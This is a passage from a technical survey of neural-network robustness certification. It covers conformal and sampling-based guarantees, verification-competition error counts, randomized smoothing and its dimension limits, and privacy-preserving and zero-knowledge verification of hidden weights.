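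Applying conformal inference directly to the network's outputs, without the surrogate, produces a box that becomes very loose when there are many outputs. Hashemi and colleagues work on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian. Certifying each pixel separately doesn't work well either. If each of 1,000 pixels keeps its label with 99.9% probability, the usual method of adding up the risks gives a total of 100%, so it can't guarantee that all the pixels keep their labels at once. The gaps in step 4 are usually much smaller than the outputs themselves, so a box around the gaps loses less precision.

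When many pixels can change, the surrogate becomes too hard to train, and computing its star set runs out of time or memory. Hashemi and colleagues therefore enclose sampled outputs in a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them, and add a "clipping block" to the end of the original network to keep its output inside the hull. This clipped network replaces the earlier surrogate and needs no training.

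Tumlin and colleagues tested the surrogate version on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the competition's benchmarks. They picked three of its 72 properties at random, let each pixel change by 1/255, and set both coverage and confidence to 99.9%. NNV3 verified all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. Tumlin and colleagues note that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so the verdict holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. The test shows that the method runs on this detector, but three properties are too few to show how often it succeeds. Sound verifiers can also handle this detector, since α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 properties in VNN-COMP 2025.

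### When a failed search counts as a proof

The competition shows the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. SobolBox, the query-based entrant, starts its search from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do. Its "holds" verdicts are unsound and come with no stated coverage or confidence. On the regular track in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues listed 55 incorrect results for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for the other four tools.

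The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the output breaks the property, every tool that answered "holds" is marked wrong. A false "holds" verdict can therefore go unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample, which is most likely when failures are rare.

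The count also includes missing or invalid counterexamples. These probably explain the 33 of SobolBox's 55 errors that came from a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles written as networks. Half of the benchmark's properties hold, but SobolBox got no credit for any of those, so it probably wasn't answering "holds" there.

The strict rule also missed many errors. Because rounding decided whether some counterexamples counted, Kaulen and colleagues scored the results again with a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox's errors rose from 55 to 437, and the whole increase came from safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers. Under the strict rule, SobolBox had received credit for 795 "holds" verdicts there, although five white-box tools had each reported at least 636 violations. With the tolerance, 382 of the 795 became errors, so about half of SobolBox's "holds" verdicts on safeNLP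 were wrong, even though the networks have only 30 inputs and SobolBox searches more thoroughly than random sampling does.

NNV had a similar result on a benchmark of 200 properties of image classifiers. Under the strict rule, it received credit for 190 "holds" verdicts and α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. With the tolerance, NNV had exactly 19 errors. Kaulen and colleagues don't state which of NNV's modes produced these verdicts. If it was the conformal mode, verdicts that are wrong as proofs about every input may still be correct as statements about 99.9% of draws.

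Some white-box tools also made errors. With the tolerance, CORA made 20 and NeuralSAT made 17, mostly on a benchmark whose designers had hidden a counterexample to every property. α,β-CROWN still made none.

In 2026, SobolBox's errors fell to 2, but its credited "holds" verdicts also fell, from 1,122 to 204, with none on safeNLP. It did well on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, with 115 correct "holds" verdicts out of 139 properties that other tools proved, and no detected errors. Ladner and colleagues list far more errors for two white-box tools, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Most of these occurred on safeNLP, where both tools also had fewer valid counterexamples than α,β-CROWN, so many were probably faulty counterexamples rather than false certificates. The organisers' long-term aim is to require a checkable proof for every "holds" verdict, which a tool that only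 queries an arbitrary network couldn't supply.

### Guarantees for a whole data distribution

Sampling can also show how robust a network is on typical inputs, instead of around one picture. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample pictures from the user's data. For each picture, they record the softmax score of the predicted class and the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which they get from a separate tool they call an oracle.

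They then look for a relation between score and distance. Suppose every sampled picture with a score of at least 0.95 has a distance of at least 0.02. A new picture breaks this pattern if its score is at least 0.95 and its distance is below 0.02. On a chart with distance on one axis and score on the other, such pictures fall in a rectangle in one corner, and every other choice of the two thresholds gives another rectangle in the same corner. Blohm and colleagues make the sample large enough that, with high confidence, it contains at least one picture from every such rectangle whose probability is at least some small number τ. A rectangle with no sampled picture must then have a probability below τ.

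The sample size depends on τ, the confidence and the VC dimension of these regions. The VC dimension is 2 regardless of the number of pixels or classes, because the chart always has two axes. For τ = 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence, the method needs 989,534 pictures. Checking a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance would need only about 50,000, but the larger sample covers every pair at once. In the example, if at least 1% of all pictures score 0.95 or higher, the method guarantees that fewer than 1% of future pictures with such scores have a distance below 0.02.

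The security that the guarantee provides depends on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues used projected gradient descent in some tests and auto_LiRPA in others. Projected gradient descent can miss a nearby adversarial example, so a guarantee based on it covers only what this attack would find. auto_LiRPA gives a sound distance, but only for networks that it can bound. The sampling works for any architecture, but both oracles need access to the weights, so neither version is fully black-box.

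In 230 runs on 40 networks, the guarantee agreed with unseen test pictures 211 times. The largest network had 9.5 million parameters. With the attack as oracle, a run on it took 39 minutes when the network had ordinary training and about five hours when it had adversarial training. With auto_LiRPA, a looser guarantee and 31,635 pictures, a run on a network with 1.7 million parameters took about four hours.

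Blohm and colleagues suspect that many of the 19 failures came from the sampling. They had no unlimited supply of new pictures, so they imitated one by adding random noise to existing ones. Their own theorem shows how sensitive the guarantee is to such a mismatch. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the sampled distribution and the real one, and a share p of sampled pictures reaches the required score, the permitted failure rate rises from τ/p to

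(τ + Λ)/(p − Λ).

With τ = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a mismatch of 0.001 raises the formula's value from 1% to 12%. A mismatch of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

### Sampled ranges inside a white-box verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten white-box bounds. CROWN needs a range for the input of every ReLU before it can bound that ReLU with two lines, and in a deep network these ranges are often much too wide. In a small example from the paper, the true output lies between −33 and 18.9, while interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32 and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the perturbation set, records the lowest and highest value at each ReLU, and uses these as the range in an otherwise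 unchanged calculation.

Sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the lines fit the activation function more closely, but they may not bound it outside the sampled range. Suppose a ReLU's input really runs from −1 to 1, but the sample contains only values from −0.9 to 1. The upper line for the sampled range is (t + 0.9)/1.9, which is about −0.05 at t = −1, where the ReLU returns 0. Because the line is below the ReLU at that point, it is not a valid upper bound, and a certificate that relies on it may be false for some inputs.

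For one ReLU, the sample size comes from the same formula as before, so 99% coverage and 99% confidence take 459 samples. To get a joint guarantee for k ReLUs, Marzari and colleagues divide the permitted failures among them and draw a separate sample for each, of size

n ≥ ln(1 − C^(1/k))/ln(1 − (1 − R)/k).

With 1,000 ReLUs, this comes to about 1.15 million samples per ReLU. The sample size still doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it now grows with the size of the network. The formula limits how often a value falls outside its range but not how far, so Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory, as CLEVER did, to estimate how far outside it falls.

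On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PT-LiRPA certified, with at least 99% confidence, values of ε up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those from two earlier probabilistic methods. Its values were also up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers, but part of that gain comes from its weaker guarantee, and Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal proofs. PT-LiRPA also gave answers on some competition problems that formal verifiers had left undecided.

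PT-LiRPA needs the network's weights and a bounding rule for every operator, so it doesn't work on a network with an operator that has no rule. It could help where a rule is sound but gives loose bounds, as with layer normalisation, though the paper develops the method for ReLU networks.

### When nobody chooses the disturbance

The case for probabilistic guarantees is strongest when no opponent controls the disturbance, as with electronic noise in a camera. Marzari and colleagues object that a formal verifier rejects a whole region because of a single bad input, however unlikely, and doesn't distinguish this case from a large unsafe region. In the linear example with 784 pixels, a sound verifier correctly refuses a certificate, because an attacker could change the label. If the only threat is independent noise in each pixel, the user needs to know the coverage. The chance of failure is then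 below 10⁻⁴² per picture, so refusing the certificate would mean rejecting a network that works.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, accept the aim of these guarantees but criticise their form. A typical guarantee combines the probability of an error under random changes, a tolerance for that probability, and a confidence that the estimate is right. Users have to justify each threshold, and the resulting statement is hard to interpret. Mu and Lim propose a single measure, tower robustness, which uses hypothesis tests to estimate how likely the model is to fail. A single rate is easier to understand, but it can't distinguish a network that fails rarely on every picture from one that fails often on a few.

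The sampling distribution also has to match the real disturbance. Pixels rarely change independently outside the laboratory. If all the weights in the linear example have the same sign, a lighting change that shifts every pixel by ε/2 in the same direction is enough to flip the label. This failure can occur without an attacker, and a certificate for independent noise does not reveal it. A certifier could sample lighting changes instead, but only if someone knows that they should be tested.

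Even when the samples come from the right distribution, 99.9% coverage may be too low. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the network could make an error every 33 seconds on average without violating the guarantee. To show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one picture in a billion fails, a certifier would need about 6.9 billion queries without a failure.

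## Certificates for a smoothed version of the network

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its certificate covers every input within a certain distance of the picture, not just 99.9% of them. This is possible because the certificate applies to a new classifier, which the certifier builds from the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this construction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the method can justify.

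### The vote and the radius

The certifier adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and asks the network for a label. The original network is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the base classifier gives most often under this noise. Let p be the probability of that label. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

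R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "8", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A change of that size could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift all 784 pixels of a digit by about 0.04 each.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make the vote as fragile as possible. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Copies with a label other than "8" make up 1% of the original cloud, and the attacker wants them to make up as much of the shifted cloud as possible. The shift makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the factor depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the shift. In the worst case, the base classifier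 therefore fails on everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For 1% of the original cloud to lie beyond it, the boundary has to be 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the picture. After the shift, the share of copies still labelled "8" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

| Distance moved | Lowest possible share of votes for "8" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

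Cohen and colleagues show that no other base classifier with the same p does worse, using an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. The proof uses only p from the base classifier, so it holds for any architecture, and even for a base classifier that answers at random. They also prove that the radius can't be improved without further information, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same p but loses the vote.

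The theorem also solves the main problem of the methods based on Lipschitz constants. DeepAgn and CLEVER had to estimate a limit on how fast the output can change, whereas adding noise sets a known one. For any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. A narrow spike in the base classifier barely affects the vote because hardly any noisy copies land on it. The signature backdoor described earlier moves a picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.09, so it cannot change the smoothed classifier's prediction for a picture certified with radius 1.16.

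The linear classifier with 784 pixels shows how smoothing differs from testing random draws. With ε = 0.1, an attacker could flip its label by moving every pixel by 0.05, an ℓ2 distance of 1.4, yet no feasible number of uniform draws would find a failure. With σ = 0.5, about 99.7% of noisy copies keep their label. From the small share that fail, the formula gives a radius of exactly 1.4, which is the distance to the boundary.

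### Estimating p

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. The count gives a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above ½, the certifier abstains. If 99,000 of the 100,000 are labelled "8", the lower bound on p is 0.9889 and the certified radius is 1.14.

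The 99.9% is the confidence that the bound on p is right, not the share of inputs for which the certificate holds. If the bound is right, the certificate holds without exception, even for inputs that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the weights.

A finite sample also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, p could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n).

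| Queries, all with the same label | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Once the number of queries n is large, multiplying it by ten raises the limit on the certified radius by only about half of σ, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

### What the user has to accept

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still be fragile at the same picture, and may even label the unaltered picture differently from most of its noisy copies. Users are protected only if they replace the network's single answer with a vote over its answers on many noisy copies.

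Predicting a label takes fewer queries than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 noisy copies. To keep the risk of returning the wrong winner below 0.1%, their procedure abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of test pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force more abstentions without leaving the certified ball. In the example with p = 0.99, moving the picture by 1.1 could reduce the share of votes for "8" to 55%, and 100 votes would almost never settle the result.

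On 2019 hardware, certifying one picture with 100,000 queries took 15 seconds for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Both networks are small by current standards.

The base classifier also has to classify very noisy pictures correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 784-pixel digit has a typical ℓ2 length of 14, about 12 times the certified radius of 1.16. An ordinary network is not trained on such pictures and often mislabels them. The certificate remains valid, but the radius is small or the smoothed label is wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Issuing the certificates required only queries to the network, but making them useful required control over its training.

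### A denoiser in front of a fixed network

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Smoothing*, removed the need to retrain the classifier by putting a denoising network in front of it. The denoiser estimates the clean picture from the noisy copy and passes the estimate to the unchanged classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the two networks together. A poor denoiser can reduce the radius but can't invalidate the certificate.

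Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser so that the classifier gives the restored picture the same label as the clean one. This produced better certificates than training it only to restore pixels, even though it left strange artefacts in the pictures. The training needs gradients from the classifier. When they had only query access, they trained the denoiser on other classifiers and relied on it to work with the hidden one. The table shows certified robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

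| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 as supplied | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With denoiser, query access | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| With denoiser, full access | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Retrained on noisy pictures | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |

Hiding the weights lowered certified accuracy only a little on ImageNet but more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41% with full access and 20% with query access only. Retraining still gave the best results on both datasets.

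Salman and colleagues also tested four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing what models the services ran. The denoisers improved the certificates for all four. To save money, the researchers used only 100 noisy copies of each of 100 pictures, with σ = 0.25. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies can't certify a radius above 0.38, even if every answer agrees.

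### Diffusion models as denoisers

Image generators called diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, which is what smoothing needs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without training either. They add noise of strength σ, set the diffusion model to that noise level, and run it once to estimate the clean image.

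A diffusion model normally generates a picture by running hundreds of times, removing a little noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that a single run worked better for smoothing. It left the picture blurry but mostly faithful, while repeated runs gave sharper pictures but sometimes added details from a different class. Diffusion models also benefited from being trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a standard classifier recognised 72.3% of pictures restored by an ordinary diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of those restored by a denoiser trained only at that noise level.

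On ImageNet, certified robust accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. The classifier was BEiT, a transformer with 305 million parameters, and the diffusion model had another 552 million. The certification required no bounding rules for attention, layer normalisation or anything inside the diffusion model. This is the strongest evidence so far for premise 4, the claim that a certifier using only queries needs no such rules.

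On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5 and 32.1% at radius 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 35.5%. Smoothing makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Without smoothing, BEiT labels 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly, while the smoothed version labels 82.8% correctly with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

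Running two large networks for every query is slow. The CIFAR-10 pair processed 825 pictures a second on one A100 graphics processor, so a certificate with 100,000 queries took about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per picture in batches of 32. A certificate with 10,000 queries would take about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy.

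### Results from 2025

The denoiser's estimate of the noise is slightly off, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. To address this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that makes the error especially harmful and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting pictures. With a transformer of 87 million parameters, certified robust accuracy on ImageNet was 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 68% and 59% in their comparison. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points. The method also needs access to the weights for fine-tuning, so it wouldn't work on a network behind a query interface.

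Another difficulty is choosing σ. A small σ gives high accuracy but can't certify large radii, while a large σ can certify them but lowers accuracy. Choosing σ separately for each picture could ease this trade-off, but an attacker might then alter the picture so that the system chooses a different σ, and the theorem would no longer apply. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label. Each has its own certified radius, and the smaller of the two applies to the whole system. The risks of a wrong estimate add up, so each classifier is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%. The paper also formalises its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

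On CIFAR-10, this raised the time per certificate from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds, with 10,000 noise samples. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system did better than an earlier variable-noise method at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But at every radius they report, one of two fixed noise levels did better than both, without fine-tuning. At radius 1.0, for example, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave 52.4% and the fine-tuned system gave 48.0%. The variable system's advantage is that users don't have to decide in advance which radius matters.

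| ImageNet results | Use of the classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Queries only | 31% | 12% | 4% | Not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Queries only | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
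| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuned | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The last row comes from a single system, while the other rows give results at the best noise level for each radius. The classifiers and test images also differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to denoising in many steps. It treats each step as a release of noisy information about the picture and adds up how much the whole sequence reveals, using differential privacy, a theory of how well noise hides individual data. The paper reports that this design can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

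### Language models

Language models need a different kind of noise. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so adding Gaussian noise to a token has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. One alternative is to hide random words and take a vote over the model's answers.

Suppose a classifier labels a 20-word text by majority vote over many queries, each of which shows two random words and hides the other 18. If an attacker replaces four words, the chance that both visible words are original is 16/20 × 15/19, or 63%, so at most 37% of the votes can change. A label that had 90% of the votes keeps at least 53% and still wins. This certificate covers replacing any four words with any others, whereas the white-box certificates for transformers discussed earlier cover only small changes to a word's embedding.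 But the classifier has to give the same label in 90% of the queries, based on only two words each time, which is unrealistic for most tasks.

Running a large language model repeatedly also takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, *CluCERT* (2025) filters the text before certification and computes the radius on the filtered version.

Models that write text raise a further problem, because counting identical outputs would miss different sentences that may give the same answer. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a separate classifier to sort the outputs into classes, then take the vote over these classes. The guarantee depends on a limit on that classifier's error rate. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with little loss. This is consistent with the radius formula for moderate values of p. If 990 of 1,000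 copies get the same label, the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is 0.99, compared with 1.14 for 99,000 of 100,000.

### When every pixel may change

All the image certificates above use ℓ2 distance. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives a change of ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d. With three colour values per pixel, d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet at the usual resolution. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 on ImageNet.

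Other kinds of noise don't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise of size σ changes this sum by about σ√d, because most of it cancels out. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the same direction changes the sum by εd. The attack therefore overcomes the noise once ε is comparable to σ/√d. For symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, they prove that the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most

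σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q),

where q is the probability of the second most common label. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind and strength could do much more than triple the radius. Uniform noise is far worse. If each pixel moves by at most b, the radius is below 2b/d whatever p is. For a 784-pixel digit and b = 0.1, that is less than 0.0003.

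*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, to certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. The result holds for any noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels. The paper concludes that smoothing can do little better than using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if the base classifier gave the same answer on all 100,000 noisy samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

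These theorems describe how much noise is needed, but not how much a classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can withstand more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image and divides the noise by four, so the larger image can take four times as much noise before its content becomes equally hard to recognise. Since √d is also four times as large, the certified ℓ∞ radius need not shrink as resolution rises. However, it doesn't grow either, and the base classifier has to cope with the extra noise.

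*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a similar limit for ℓ2 certificates, proved by Wu and colleagues in 2021. For continuous noise that is symmetric around zero, the certified radius is less than 5/√d times a length that a fraction of roughly p of the noise samples stay below. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so for a fixed σ the limit stays near 5σ at any resolution, despite the 1/√d factor.

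The dimension limit may be avoidable. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a related limit for methods that use only the probability of the correct label under noise. A certifier that collects more information about the base classifier could do better. The proof also covers only two classes, and it is unclear whether an equally strong limit holds for more.

### Comparison with white-box certificates

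Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a white-box method on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 distance. The white-box method came from Wong and colleagues, who in 2018 had trained a small residual network so that their verifier could certify it. Smoothing with the same small architecture certified more pictures at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing with a 110-layer network did better at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's advantage partly to the white-box training, which restricts the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. However, the white-box certificates were deterministic and applied to the network itself.

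Smoothing also works on larger images than the other methods. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verifiers scale up to networks for CIFAR-10, linear bounds up to Tiny ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes), and smoothing up to ImageNet.

How well smoothing certifies against ℓ∞ changes depends on their maximum size, ε. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.43, so the 63.0% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported at radius 0.5 also holds for these changes. With changes of up to 8/255, the distance can reach 1.74, and the system of Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% at radius 1.75.

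Smoothing does especially well on transformers. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's best certified robust accuracy from white-box bounds on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures was 2.6% at ε = 0.01, for a single-block transformer with 34.6% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' unmodified vision transformer, combined with a denoiser and a vote, certified 45.3% of colour pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, which covers every ℓ∞ change up to 0.0135. The networks differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method. But it does show that a user who accepts a smoothed classifier can get useful certificates for transformers far beyond the reach of current white-box bounds.

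White-box verifiers keep one advantage for ℓ∞ changes, because they can use the weights to identify which pixel values matter. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures uses only one pixel value and would change its label if that value moved by 0.3. A white-box verifier computes this from the weights and certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Smoothing finds the correct ℓ2 radius, also 0.3, but the vote doesn't show that the other 3,071 values are irrelevant. Its ℓ∞ certificate must also hold for a classifier that uses them all, so smoothing divides the ℓ2 radius by √3,072 and certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0054.

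## Withheld weights and the gap between model and deployed system

Two reasons for certifying by queries apply as much to an old convolutional network as to a new design. The certifier may not have the weights, and a proof about the network's mathematical definition may not hold for the program that runs it.

### An auditor without the weights

Companies that sell access to a network usually keep its weights secret, because the weights are valuable and can reveal information about the training data. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk from their symptoms. Disclosing the weights could expose health records that US law protects.

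A customer or outside auditor of such a service can only send inputs and read the outputs. They can still estimate coverage by random sampling, or build a smoothed classifier around the service, as Salman and colleagues did with four commercial ones. But without access to the network's internals, they can't run a white-box verifier or confirm a Lipschitz constant that the provider states.

Auditing by queries also has drawbacks. The auditor must send every test picture to the provider, which is a problem if the pictures are medical scans. The provider also controls the answers. It could run a more robust network during the audit and switch back afterwards, which no query sent during the audit would reveal. It could also have planted an undetectable backdoor.

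### Computing bounds on hidden weights

Secret weights don't always rule out white-box methods. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets a model owner and a data owner compute CROWN-style bounds together without revealing the image to the model owner or the weights to the data owner.

The owner of a secret number splits it into two shares that add up to it, keeps one and sends the other. The shares wrap around at 2⁶⁴, like the hours on a clock, so either one alone looks random. To add two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. Multiplication needs a third party, the dealer, who gives both sides shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product. To multiply x by y, the parties reveal only x − a and y − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random. They then compute shares of

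xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

The ReLU is harder, because its bounding rule has three cases and neither party may learn which one applies. Song and colleagues replace the cases with a single formula. If the ReLU's input lies between l and u, both of its lines get the slope

max(0, u)/(max(0, u) + max(0, −l)).

This slope is 1 if the input is always positive, 0 if it is always negative, and u/(u − l) if the ReLU is unstable. Fast-Lin, an older method, gives both lines the same slope, and its bounds are generally looser than CROWN's.

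Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks, five for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The smallest had 2 layers of 20 neurons and the largest had 10 layers of 200. SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as an ordinary implementation on every image. Runs took 0.1 to 200 seconds. On the largest network, the parties exchanged 604 MB and used 31 GB of random data prepared in advance. Each run compares the predicted class with one rival, so a full certificate for ten classes takes nine comparisons. At ε = 0.1, neither SecureCROWN nor the ordinary implementation certified any image on the MNIST networks.

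Matching verdicts in tests don't prove that the method is sound. To avoid dividing by zero, SecureCROWN adds 0.0001 to the denominator, which makes the slopes slightly too small. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line reaches only 0.99995 at t = 1, where the ReLU returns 1, so it is not a valid upper bound. A certificate whose margin is barely above zero could therefore be false. Song and colleagues raised the constant to 1,000 times its usual value on one network, and no verdict changed. They leave a provably sound version to future work.

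The privacy guarantee requires both parties to be semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. It also requires that the dealer not collude with either of them. The number and widths of the layers are public. These terms suit a hospital and a supplier who want to cooperate, but are less suitable for an auditor who distrusts the provider, because a dishonest provider could depart from the protocol or enter the weights of a different network.

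Extra cryptographic checks can catch a party that breaks the protocol, but they add a lot of running time and data exchange. Using a general-purpose toolkit on a five-layer digit network, Song and colleagues estimated that the checks raised the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN's specialised protocol, which has no such checks, needed 4.3 seconds and 113 MB. Even with the checks, the auditor would not know whether the weights entered were those of the deployed model.

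SecureCROWN also leaves premise 1 intact. It hides the numbers in the calculation, but the calculation is still bound propagation, so every operator needs a bounding rule, which must now work without branching. Some operators are easy to add. The owner can merge batch normalisation into the layer before it, and a skip connection needs a verifier that can combine branches but no new cryptography. Convolutions would work in principle, but the current protocol would treat each one as a full matrix, with up to 65,536 rows and columns in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Verifying that network would mean exchanging terabytes of data. Sigmoid and tanh need new branch-free rules. For attention, Song and colleagues say mature linear bounds have to come first, because tight verification is still difficult even when nothing is secret.

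### Proofs about a committed model

A zero-knowledge proof suits a distrustful auditor better, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system, the model owner issues a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The owner then runs CROWN in private and proves that the resulting bounds are correct for the committed weights.

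PANDA's proofs are practical because checking a bound is easier than finding one. CROWN needs a numerical search to find good bounding lines for a sigmoid, but PANDA leaves the search out of the proof and verifies each pair of lines with four inequalities, each checked at a single point. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, the owner took 5 minutes to produce a proof and the auditor took 10 seconds to check it. The auditor doesn't have to trust the owner to follow the protocol, but the owner learns which picture the proof is about. PANDA handles sigmoid and tanh, but like SecureCROWN, it needs CROWN to have a rule for each operator.

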